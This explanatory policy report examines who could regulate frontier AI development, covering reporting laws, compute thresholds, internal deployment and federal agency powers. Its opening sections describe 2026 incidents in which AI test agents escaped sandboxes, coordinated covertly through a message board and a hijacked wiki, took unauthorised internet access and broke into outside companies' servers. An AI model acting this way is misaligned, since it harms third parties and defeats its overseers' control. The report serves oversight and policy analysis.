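# Who could regulate frontier AI development: gaps in oversight and why regulators struggle to coordinate

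## What frontier AI development is and what overseeing it requires

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the best known. Most countries have no public body whose job is to supervise how these companies build and test their models and use them in-house. Mainly specialists worried about this until July 2026, when developers began to disclose that models under test had reached the open internet and broken into the computers of organisations unconnected to the tests.

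### The containment failures of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. The company did not know whose system it was. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the police. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the break-in.

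OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Its researchers had been measuring how well several models, including a research model it never intended to release, could attack software. The models ran with reduced safeguards inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have had no route to the internet. But the sandboxes could reach one internal service that fetched software packages. The agents (copies of a model, each working through a task by itself) found flaws in that service and used it to get online and as a message board for one another. Some of the 898 test problems may have had no solution, as 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on those problems looked elsewhere for answers and got into Hugging Face, though no human had told them to go there. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents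 found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, more than a week after the intrusion began. In late May, an internal team had already seen agents using the message board and getting forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the package service, and staff repaired it and restarted the tests. The leaders handling that outage did not know about the message board.

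OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which a Claude model entered a real organisation's systems. The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. A testing contractor, Irregular, had left internet access open through a misunderstanding, while the models were told they had none and that everything they met was a simulation. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. In early August Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability after the same contractor made the same kind of mistake.

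Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and told the contractor and the affected organisations four days later. OpenAI locked away the research model, paused reinforcement learning on models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it rebuilt its security. The companies chose these serious and expensive steps themselves and decided how far to take them.

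### Who had to know, and who could have ordered a halt

California's reporting law for frontier developers, SB 53, gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. New York and Illinois define the term identically. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the California office said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find that three of the definition's four categories require actual injury or enormous damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. They think the July events arguably fall outside it. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke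 Into Another Company*, says without qualification that no state's reporting duty applied.

European law led to a similar result for a different reason. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the think tank cep, points out that the EU AI Act excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The model chiefly responsible for the break-in never went on the market. The exclusion applies less clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol, a second OpenAI model that played a smaller part, if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe.

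Most of what governments learned came from companies that chose to tell them. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In its account of its first three cases, Anthropic describes notifying its contractor and the affected organisations, but mentions no report to a public authority. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) had to ask Meta, in a letter of 7 August, whether it had notified any federal agency.

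Even fewer authorities had the power to stop the tests. Booth found no law that governs the security of models a company runs internally. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen attorneys general from other states wrote to OpenAI, asking it to keep its records and to "immediately cease and desist" from tests of this kind. The letter was a request; to compel a stop, an attorney general would generally have to persuade a court that the company had broken, or was about to break, an existing law. On 21 August Alabama issued a subpoena, which is legally binding but can only compel the disclosure of information. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) gives the grounds for it.

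California's attorney general may have been better placed than the others. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, says that OpenAI signed a binding agreement with that office, including security commitments, when it restructured in 2025. If so, the closest thing to lasting public authority over OpenAI's testing came from that restructuring, and it would not have covered Anthropic or Meta.

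### The stages of development

A developer first trains a model by running a very large body of text and other data through a network and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the data well. In a later phase of training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scores highly. Testing, also called evaluation, measures what the model can do and how it behaves. In internal deployment, the company uses the model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, before a public release or without one. Release makes the model available to customers or to anyone who wants to download it.

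In practice the stages overlap, and the July break-in spanned several of them. An agent first messaged other agents on 12 May, during a training run. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing. The day before OpenAI disclosed the attack, it revealed that it had shut down a separate internal deployment after that model also escaped its sandbox. None of the models had outside customers at the time.

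Developers' precautions are usually strongest at release. When OpenAI later reran its hacking test with the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of those monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

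Some tests need to run without the full protections of a released product. Developers remove these protections to find out what the model could do for someone who got around them, which they need to know to decide how strong the protections should be. Anthropic points out that such testing is safe only if the environment is contained. An overseer should therefore examine the containment during testing, which a regulator that inspects only finished products will never see.

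This matters more as the gap widens between the models companies use internally and the ones they sell. Arnold and Llerena expect frontier developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. They also expect the models used internally to be more capable than the public ones and often to run with fewer safeguards.

### Recklessness and the missing standard of care

US prosecutors can use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against a person who breaks into a company's servers, but the statute is built around intentional intrusion, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents inside Hugging Face. Recklessness is the more natural accusation. The usual American definition comes from the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have followed. Roughly, people act recklessly when they knowingly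 take a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in their situation.

The first difficulty is establishing what OpenAI knew. The fifteen attorneys general argue that the company was on notice, citing press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape the company's constraints and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. According to OpenAI, one team saw the warning signs in May, but the people who restarted the tests in July did not grasp them. A court would have to decide whose awareness counts as the company's. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated with OpenAI's permission and might have clarified this. But Mission Local reports that the company confined them to an 18-day window starting on 26 June, a month after the first signs, and that they agreed not to examine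 whether it had acted properly on what it knew.

Whether the risk was unjustifiable is also debatable. OpenAI was running the tests to learn what safeguards its models would need, which is what most critics of the industry want developers to do.

The hardest part to establish is the gross departure, because there must be a normal level of care to depart from. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems used in nuclear plants, told Booth that a sandbox connected to a package service was never truly sealed. OpenAI looks careless by the standards of nuclear safety, but it is harder to say whether it was careless by the standards of AI development. Anthropic concedes that monitoring its test logs in real time would have helped to expose its open internet connection sooner. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), even the UK government's AI Security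 Institute, whose job is to test frontier models, reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. A defence lawyer could fairly argue that everyone in the field worked this way in July 2026.

Courts do not have to accept that defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 negligence case, an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them. The court reasoned that a whole trade can lag behind what prudence requires. But this approach leaves a judge to invent the standard after the harm has occurred, with experts on both sides, and proving recklessness requires much more than proving ordinary negligence.

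Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses or radioactive material work under established laws and protocols, so an investigator can check whether staff followed them. Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that AI model testing has no equivalent standards yet.

### Five powers

*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) lists the jobs proposed for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices US stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. They include setting test standards, inspecting laboratories, demanding records, certifying models, ordering repairs, suspending releases and imposing fines. These jobs can be grouped into five powers over developers: to obtain information, to judge it, to permit or refuse an activity, to order correction, and to punish.

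Information can come from routine reports, subpoenas, inspections or direct access to a model. The weakest source is the incident report, and existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena list what an official would want to know about the July incident, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what in the task pushed the models towards cheating, and whether anything similar had happened before. A reporting duty also covers only what the developer has noticed, while a body with full powers to gather information could investigate for itself. This spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and passed messages on it for two months in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

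To judge the material it receives, an overseer needs technical staff, computing power and some idea of good practice. The volume alone is a problem. The attorneys general quote a Reuters report that even OpenAI's employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data their tests produce. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has a staff of roughly 30, by Gold's count. An agency that small can demand every transcript and still depend on the developer to identify the important ones.

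The power to require permission is the one that works before any harm occurs. A legislature could apply it at any stage, for example by requiring an authority's approval before a training run above a certain size, a hacking test or a release. Its usefulness depends on the stage chosen, and a permit required only for release would not have affected what happened in July.

Correction applies to work already under way. The authority stops a test, requires a better sandbox or keeps a model offline until someone independent has checked the repair. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive the most severe kind of alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. No government department works that fast, so the authority would probably have to order developers to keep such procedures, and then control the restart.

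The last requirement is punishment, through fines, loss of permission or prosecution. It also supports the other four, since a duty to report means little if false reports go unpunished. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the main rules or supplying incomplete information. But punishment, like a finding of recklessness, is hard to justify where no rule defines what a careful laboratory does.

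Several bodies can share the powers a complete overseer needs. Frazier argues that they should, because a single agency that wrote the standards, investigated, judged and penalised could decide the fate of whole companies. He would let competing private organisations do the testing and auditing. A federal agency would either make any decision to force disclosure, suspend a model or impose a penalty, or review it before it took effect. This division can work as long as some body holds each power and the findings reach whoever can act on them.

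### Gaps and overlaps

Oversight can fail because no body holds a given power (a gap) or because several bodies each hold part of it (an overlap). Both problems were present after the July break-in. Fifteen attorneys general, a senator and California's investigators were all asking OpenAI or Meta for much the same records. Yet the tests could begin without any authority's permission, and no agency had clear authority to stop them.

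Gaps and overlaps need different remedies. Only a new law, or a broad reading of an existing one, can fill a gap. An overlap needs someone to decide which agency leads and what each shares with the others, and adding another agency may make it worse. Overlap can also be useful, since a second agency may catch what the first misses. Gold describes US federal work on AI as split among the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the White House's cyber office, and reports that administration officials defend the arrangement as right for a technology that affects so many industries. The danger is that each office assumes another is dealing with the problem, while the number of offices involved makes AI development look better supervised than it is.

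Most of the political response treated the July incident as evidence of a gap in the rules. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models to a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law that the company's own incident had failed to trigger (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). A containment rule would give investigators a standard to compare a laboratory's conduct with, but it would not settle which office reads the test logs or which one can halt a run.

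## Where legal duties begin: research, internal use and release

Most AI law takes effect when a company puts a product on the market. The EU took this approach from product safety law, which mainly covers goods that can hurt people once someone buys them. But a frontier model can act on the world while its developer is still training or testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A company can therefore do some of its riskiest work before it owes a duty to any authority.

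### Europe, China and the US federal government

The EU AI Act excludes research in two places. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This would cover a university model built to study language, but probably not a model that also writes code for a company's products. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. It matters more to frontier developers because it applies whatever the model's purpose. According to the Act's preamble, the exclusions exist because the law should respect the freedom of science and not undermine research.

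Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data about it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did act in the real world, but OpenAI meant them to stay in a sandbox, so the accident fits the definition poorly.

The EU AI Act is less clear about internal use. According to its preamble, the duties on general-purpose models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The meaning of "essential" is open to dispute. A model that writes most of the code behind a commercial chatbot might count, but a company running that model only in California would also dispute whether European law applied to it.

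The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, covers earlier stages of development. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign the safety chapter promise to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, with lighter tests during development at points they set in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation or more staff get access. They send a full report on the model around the time of its release to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. However, the code rests on a legal duty that applies to companies that put models on the European market. Officials can ask how a model behaved during training once a company sells it there, but they have much weaker grounds to ask if the company never does.

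China draws a similar line. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, govern services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 expressly exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. The measures include rules about training, such as a requirement to use lawfully obtained data, but these apply to service providers. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model and use it for its own research without being subject to the measures.

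In the United States, federal review is voluntary and, under Executive Order 14409, timed to a model's release. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied earlier in development. It required companies to report planned and ongoing training of the largest models, along with the measures protecting them from theft. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### California's rule on internal use

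California's SB 53 is unusual in covering unreleased models. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a large enough model, even if it never releases one. The largest developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they measure and limit catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

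This duty is narrow. "Catastrophic" means contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The office receives a summary written by the company. The statute gives the office no power to refuse an internal deployment and sets no level of risk at which the company must stop. The statute also doesn't define "internal use". Staff who use a model to write software are plainly using it internally, but a company could say that when it runs a hacking test on a model, it is studying the model, not using it.

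An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to have a written safety plan and the ability to shut a model down before they started training it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, thinks Newsom should have signed it, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

### How a compute threshold works

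Legislators also have to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate, preferably before those models are built. Most have chosen a compute threshold, so the law applies to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. The threshold refers to the total over all of training, not to the speed of the computers.

Engineers usually estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. Parameters are essentially the network's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it processes. The factor is six because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the network processes a token, and about four more when the training process works out how to adjust that parameter. For models that use only part of the network for each token, engineers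 count only the active parameters. A developer can check the estimate by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and the speed each chip actually achieves. At realistic speeds, 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take a little over three months to perform 10^26 operations.

The EU chose 10^25 and the American states 10^26, largely because they chose at different times and had different models in mind. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the strongest public model in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, so the EU's figure covered the best models of that year. Biden's order used 10^26, above any model then known, and SB 1047 adopted the same number. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes the 10^26 threshold as a rough attempt to cover the generation after GPT-4. The paper finds nothing in the technical literature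 to suggest that models become especially dangerous at that level.

In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings the heaviest duties. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Because companies allocate computing power well in advance, the duty to notify can begin before training ends. The developer can then argue that the model is less capable than its training computation suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as its test results or number of users.

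California's classification is more mechanical. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, and no official can add a model below this threshold. A company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The internal-use duties apply only to large frontier developers. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them.

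### What goes into the count

Early thresholds rested on the assumption that nearly all computation went into pretraining, the first phase of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan put pretraining's share at the time at roughly 99 percent. By mid-2025, they report, industry observers thought that later stages such as reinforcement learning took 10 to 20 percent, and many expected that share to grow. If it does, a law that counts only pretraining would miss an increasing share of the computation.

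Both laws count more than the original training run. SB 53 includes any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data), reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU Act's preamble includes all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, and names fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data.

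The omission can decide whether a model is covered. A hypothetical developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 60 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, this takes 7.2 × 10^25 operations. Ten trillion of those tokens are synthetic, generated by a larger model with 500 billion active parameters. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 1 × 10^25. The developer then uses 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and, a few months later, another 1 × 10^25 for a second round.

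| Stage | Operations added (× 10^25) | Total without synthetic data (× 10^25) | Total with synthetic data (× 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Writing synthetic data | 1.0 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| Second round of reinforcement learning | 1.0 | 10.2 | 11.2 |

The model passes the EU's threshold early in pretraining. In California, it becomes a frontier model after the first round of reinforcement learning if synthetic data counts, and after the second if it does not. Between those two points, the company could use the model internally for months while its lawyers and the state disagreed about whether SB 53 applied.

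Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and a statute might count the repeated work once or twice. A model that keeps learning after release has no obvious end to its training. A developer might use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then train a stronger successor that stays under the threshold. Lawmakers can answer these questions, but states may answer them differently, and companies will have reason to arrange their training around the answers.

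### Frontier models below the threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification from the company that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, so a broader definition of training would not by itself put these models above the threshold.

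Kaplan's statement does not identify the models. Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more training compute. If so, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under SB 53, with duties concerning those models. Its other models could fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model even if they were stronger than any the legislature had in mind when it passed the law. Outsiders could not have worked this out, because public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

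This is because developers have found ways to get more from each operation. Kaplan argues that these improvements have driven most of the recent growth in capability. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports the article's further prediction that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. SB 53 would then no longer apply to that developer at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan had expected the opposite problem, that frontier models would soon pass any threshold set in 2025 and many less capable models would follow. Their broader claim that training compute would become a worse guide to capability has held up better than that forecast.

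Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations, according to 机器之心. This would cover a model trained with a fifth of the computation in California's current threshold, and the revenue test would still exempt small companies from the heaviest duties. Lawmakers would also have to keep lowering the threshold. If the same capability took a third as much computation each year as the year before, efficiency gains would offset a tenfold reduction in about two years.

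Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, could replace compute as the measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories voluntarily agree on limits based partly on this loss, and a legislature could write the same measure into a statute. Kaplan, who shares the aim, objects that loss does not capture anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. In the figures that 机器之心 reproduces, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scores lower on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests (137 against 149). A limit set between those two losses would restrict the weaker model but not the stronger one. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers do not pay for low loss.

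The capability index is harder to game, since a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. But a developer can test a model's abilities only after training it, which is too late to decide whether a law should apply to the training. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would also give developers a reason not to look for them, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn. The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. It may work best as an early warning, with officials able to add models based on other evidence, as the Commission already can.

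### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by regulating companies. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though they offer the figure as an illustration. A covered company's duties would apply to its activities as a whole, including how it trains and tests models, guards its research secrets and vets its staff.

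They compare frontier AI with finance, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drugs are regulated product by product because a medicine takes years to develop and does not change once it ships. They counted only five to ten companies at the AI frontier in the United States, and these companies change slowly, while their models change constantly. Some risks also aren't tied to a single model. A thief could steal the method for training a powerful system, or hundreds of small models could together do something that none could do alone. The July break-in resembled the second case because many agents worked together. A company-based law would have covered OpenAI whatever the size of the models involved, but it would have helped only if it included a rule about sandboxes.

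Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, which measures a company's research budget, is likely to hold up better than a compute threshold for companies that discover new methods. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company can therefore have an enormous research budget even if its final training run is modest. A small company may still build something dangerous cheaply, and Kaplan's figures seem to strengthen this concern, since if frontier training takes less computation than regulators assumed, it may also take less money. The trigger is much weaker against companies that copy published methods or modify a model whose weights anyone can download.

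Definitions would cause trouble here too. Accountants would have to separate general-purpose AI research from a technology company's other work. A developer could divide its spending among subsidiaries, contractors and joint ventures unless the law counted them together. The law could also cover too much, since a harmless experiment at a large company might require paperwork that the same experiment at a university would not. The proposal partly addresses these problems by leaving the details of the duties open, so that a legislature could begin with light ones.

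SB 53 combines the two approaches. It covers developers based on the compute used to train their models, then places heavier duties on those with more revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars without selling a product. A laboratory like that could train a model with more than 10^26 operations, use it only for its own research and never owe California an assessment of internal use, because it has no sales revenue. A test based on research spending would cover such a laboratory. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice (Ziosi et al., 2026), treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

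### The argument over internal deployment

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues (2025) made the fullest early case for regulating internal deployment. Like Arnold and Llerena, they expect companies to use the most advanced systems internally first. Their main worry is that a company will use a model to do AI research, and that the model will have aims its developers did not intend and pass them on to its successors or weaken the safeguards around them. Each generation would speed up the next, leaving people less time to notice. They also worry that a company could gain enormous economic or political power this way without outsiders knowing. They point out that in fields such as research on dangerous pathogens, rules apply long before anyone has a product to sell.

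Outsiders used to have to infer largely for themselves how far internal models were ahead of public ones, but Anthropic has since given figures. The charts that 机器之心 describes include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. That gap is larger than the one between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Kaplan confirms that the internal model with the lowest loss is the strongest that Anthropic now deploys inside the company. A law that applies only after release would not cover that model until it had helped with months of research, and might never cover it.

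Companies are beginning to let outsiders examine their work, but they still set the conditions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research AI carries out and how well staff oversee its AI agents. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. When METR examined how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, it could publish its main conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

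One argument against regulating internal use is that a developer's internal experiments contain its most valuable secrets, and every report to a government creates another copy that someone could steal. The larger objection is that such a duty would burden ordinary research. A laboratory produces many versions of a model in a month, most of them intermediate copies or failed ideas. If staff had to assess each one before trying it, research would slow down, including some safety research, for very little gain in safety. The EU's legislators accepted a version of this argument when they wrote Article 2(8) of the AI Act.

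The objection is convincing against a rule that covers every experiment, but weaker against one that applies when a company gives a new and more capable model broad access to its systems or uses it for AI research. Anthropic's charts show three models in four months that might trigger such a rule. Fully assessing each would be a real burden, but a small one for a company of that size. The hard part is defining the trigger so that a company cannot avoid it by expanding a model's role gradually.

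Both governments and developers have begun to propose earlier starting points. In November 2026, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) explains that the state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The legislature has yet to act on these recommendations. Kaplan discusses a narrower idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a company would wait a number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on AI capabilities, so that evaluators could examine it first. Ordinary experiments on the model could continue during the wait.

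## US federal agencies and the existing powers they could use

Until Congress passes a law on frontier AI, federal officials have to rely on laws it wrote for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of them, an export control law, and Anthropic took its two most powerful models offline worldwide the same evening.

### Where an agency's authority comes from

A US agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, describe the "organic statutes" that set out what each agency may regulate and how. Some agencies have much narrower powers, but a typical regulator can demand documents, decide individual cases, and impose fines or go to court. It can also write binding rules, usually after publishing a draft and responding to public comments.

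When a new technology appears, an agency looks for wording in an old statute that is broad enough to cover it. For forty years the courts made this fairly easy. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, judges accepted any reasonable agency interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended that practice in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, concluded in *Supreme Court’s Chevron Ruling Underscores the Need for Clear Congressional Action* that Congress would have to give any AI safety regulator its authority expressly.

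The major questions doctrine is a separate obstacle. Under it, an agency that claims power over something of great economic or political importance needs more than a plausible reading of a statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the EPA argued that its duty to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants let it push the industry towards different ways of generating electricity. As Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* recounts, the Court found this wording too broad to support such a plan and demanded "clear congressional authorization". A federal licensing requirement for every large training run would very probably need the same authorization.

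Neither doctrine rules out federal action on AI. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, and judges have traditionally deferred more to the executive on national security. The doctrines most threaten broad, lasting rules, which companies would challenge immediately. An order to a single company is harder to stop because the company may have to comply before a court reviews it.

### What each body can reach

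*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal survey by LawAI, concludes that existing law could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models. Individual statutes can still support parts of such a system. The table compares these statutes against the five powers a complete overseer would have: information, judgement, permission, correction and punishment.

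| Body | Main statute | What it can reach in frontier development | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's export control bureau | Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Foreign access to a model's weights and, arguably, to the running model | A safety standard to judge by; permission over work that involves no foreign person |
| The president and delegated agencies | Defense Production Act (1950) | Records of training, testing and security; supplies of chips | A clear power to forbid training or order safer practice |
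| Federal Trade Commission | FTC Act (1914) | False claims about safety; practices likely to injure consumers | Permission; fines for most first offences |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Securities Acts (1933 and 1934) | What developers tell investors | Permission; correction of laboratory practice |
| Justice Department | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (1986) | Intentional break-ins | Routine information; permission |
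| CISA | Homeland Security Act (2002), as amended | Software flaws and attacks on critical infrastructure | Permission, correction and punishment of developers |
| Energy Department | Atomic Energy Act (1954) | Nuclear weapons information in a model or its answers | All five powers outside the nuclear field |
| National Security Agency | National Security Agency Act (1959) and presidential directives | Cyber abilities of models that developers share | Any means of compelling a developer |

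The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president steer private industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the government to collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden's reporting rule for large training runs appears to have rested on this section. The Commerce Department had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of industries that supply the military, so a continuing duty to report was unusual. LawAI considers the main legal objections weak. A May 2026 article in Lawfare argues, by contrast, that governing frontier models goes well beyond the marginal role intended for this part of the Act.

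Another part of the Act lets the president prioritize government contracts and allocate scarce materials. In theory, officials could reserve chips for developers that meet safety conditions. But no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, according to LawAI, and during the Covid pandemic the Trump and Biden administrations used the Act to get more masks, ventilators and vaccines, not to restrict anything. Section 708 may be more useful. It protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement the president has approved, so rival developers could agree on containment standards or even a pause in training.

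Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is permanent, but section 705 lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it, and any AI reporting duty that depended on section 705 would lapse with it. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as the expiry date for most of the Act and describes a House bill that would extend it by five years. The bill would also allow the government to prioritise contracts only in declared emergencies. The administration was still using the Act in October, when it offered up to $150 million for oil refining, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

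The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC used this test to set data security standards without a data security law. It sued companies that were careless with customers' data, and most settled by agreeing to specific security measures and outside audits. In several cases, the companies also had to delete models built from illegally collected data. LawAI suggests that the FTC set AI safety standards in the same way.

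A deception case might be simpler, since a developer that publishes a safety framework and ignores it has arguably misled its customers. The FTC can also demand confidential information for an industry study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. But its role is to protect consumers and competition, and a model breaking into another company's servers doesn't fit easily within that. LawAI saw little sign in 2024 that the commission wanted a wider role.

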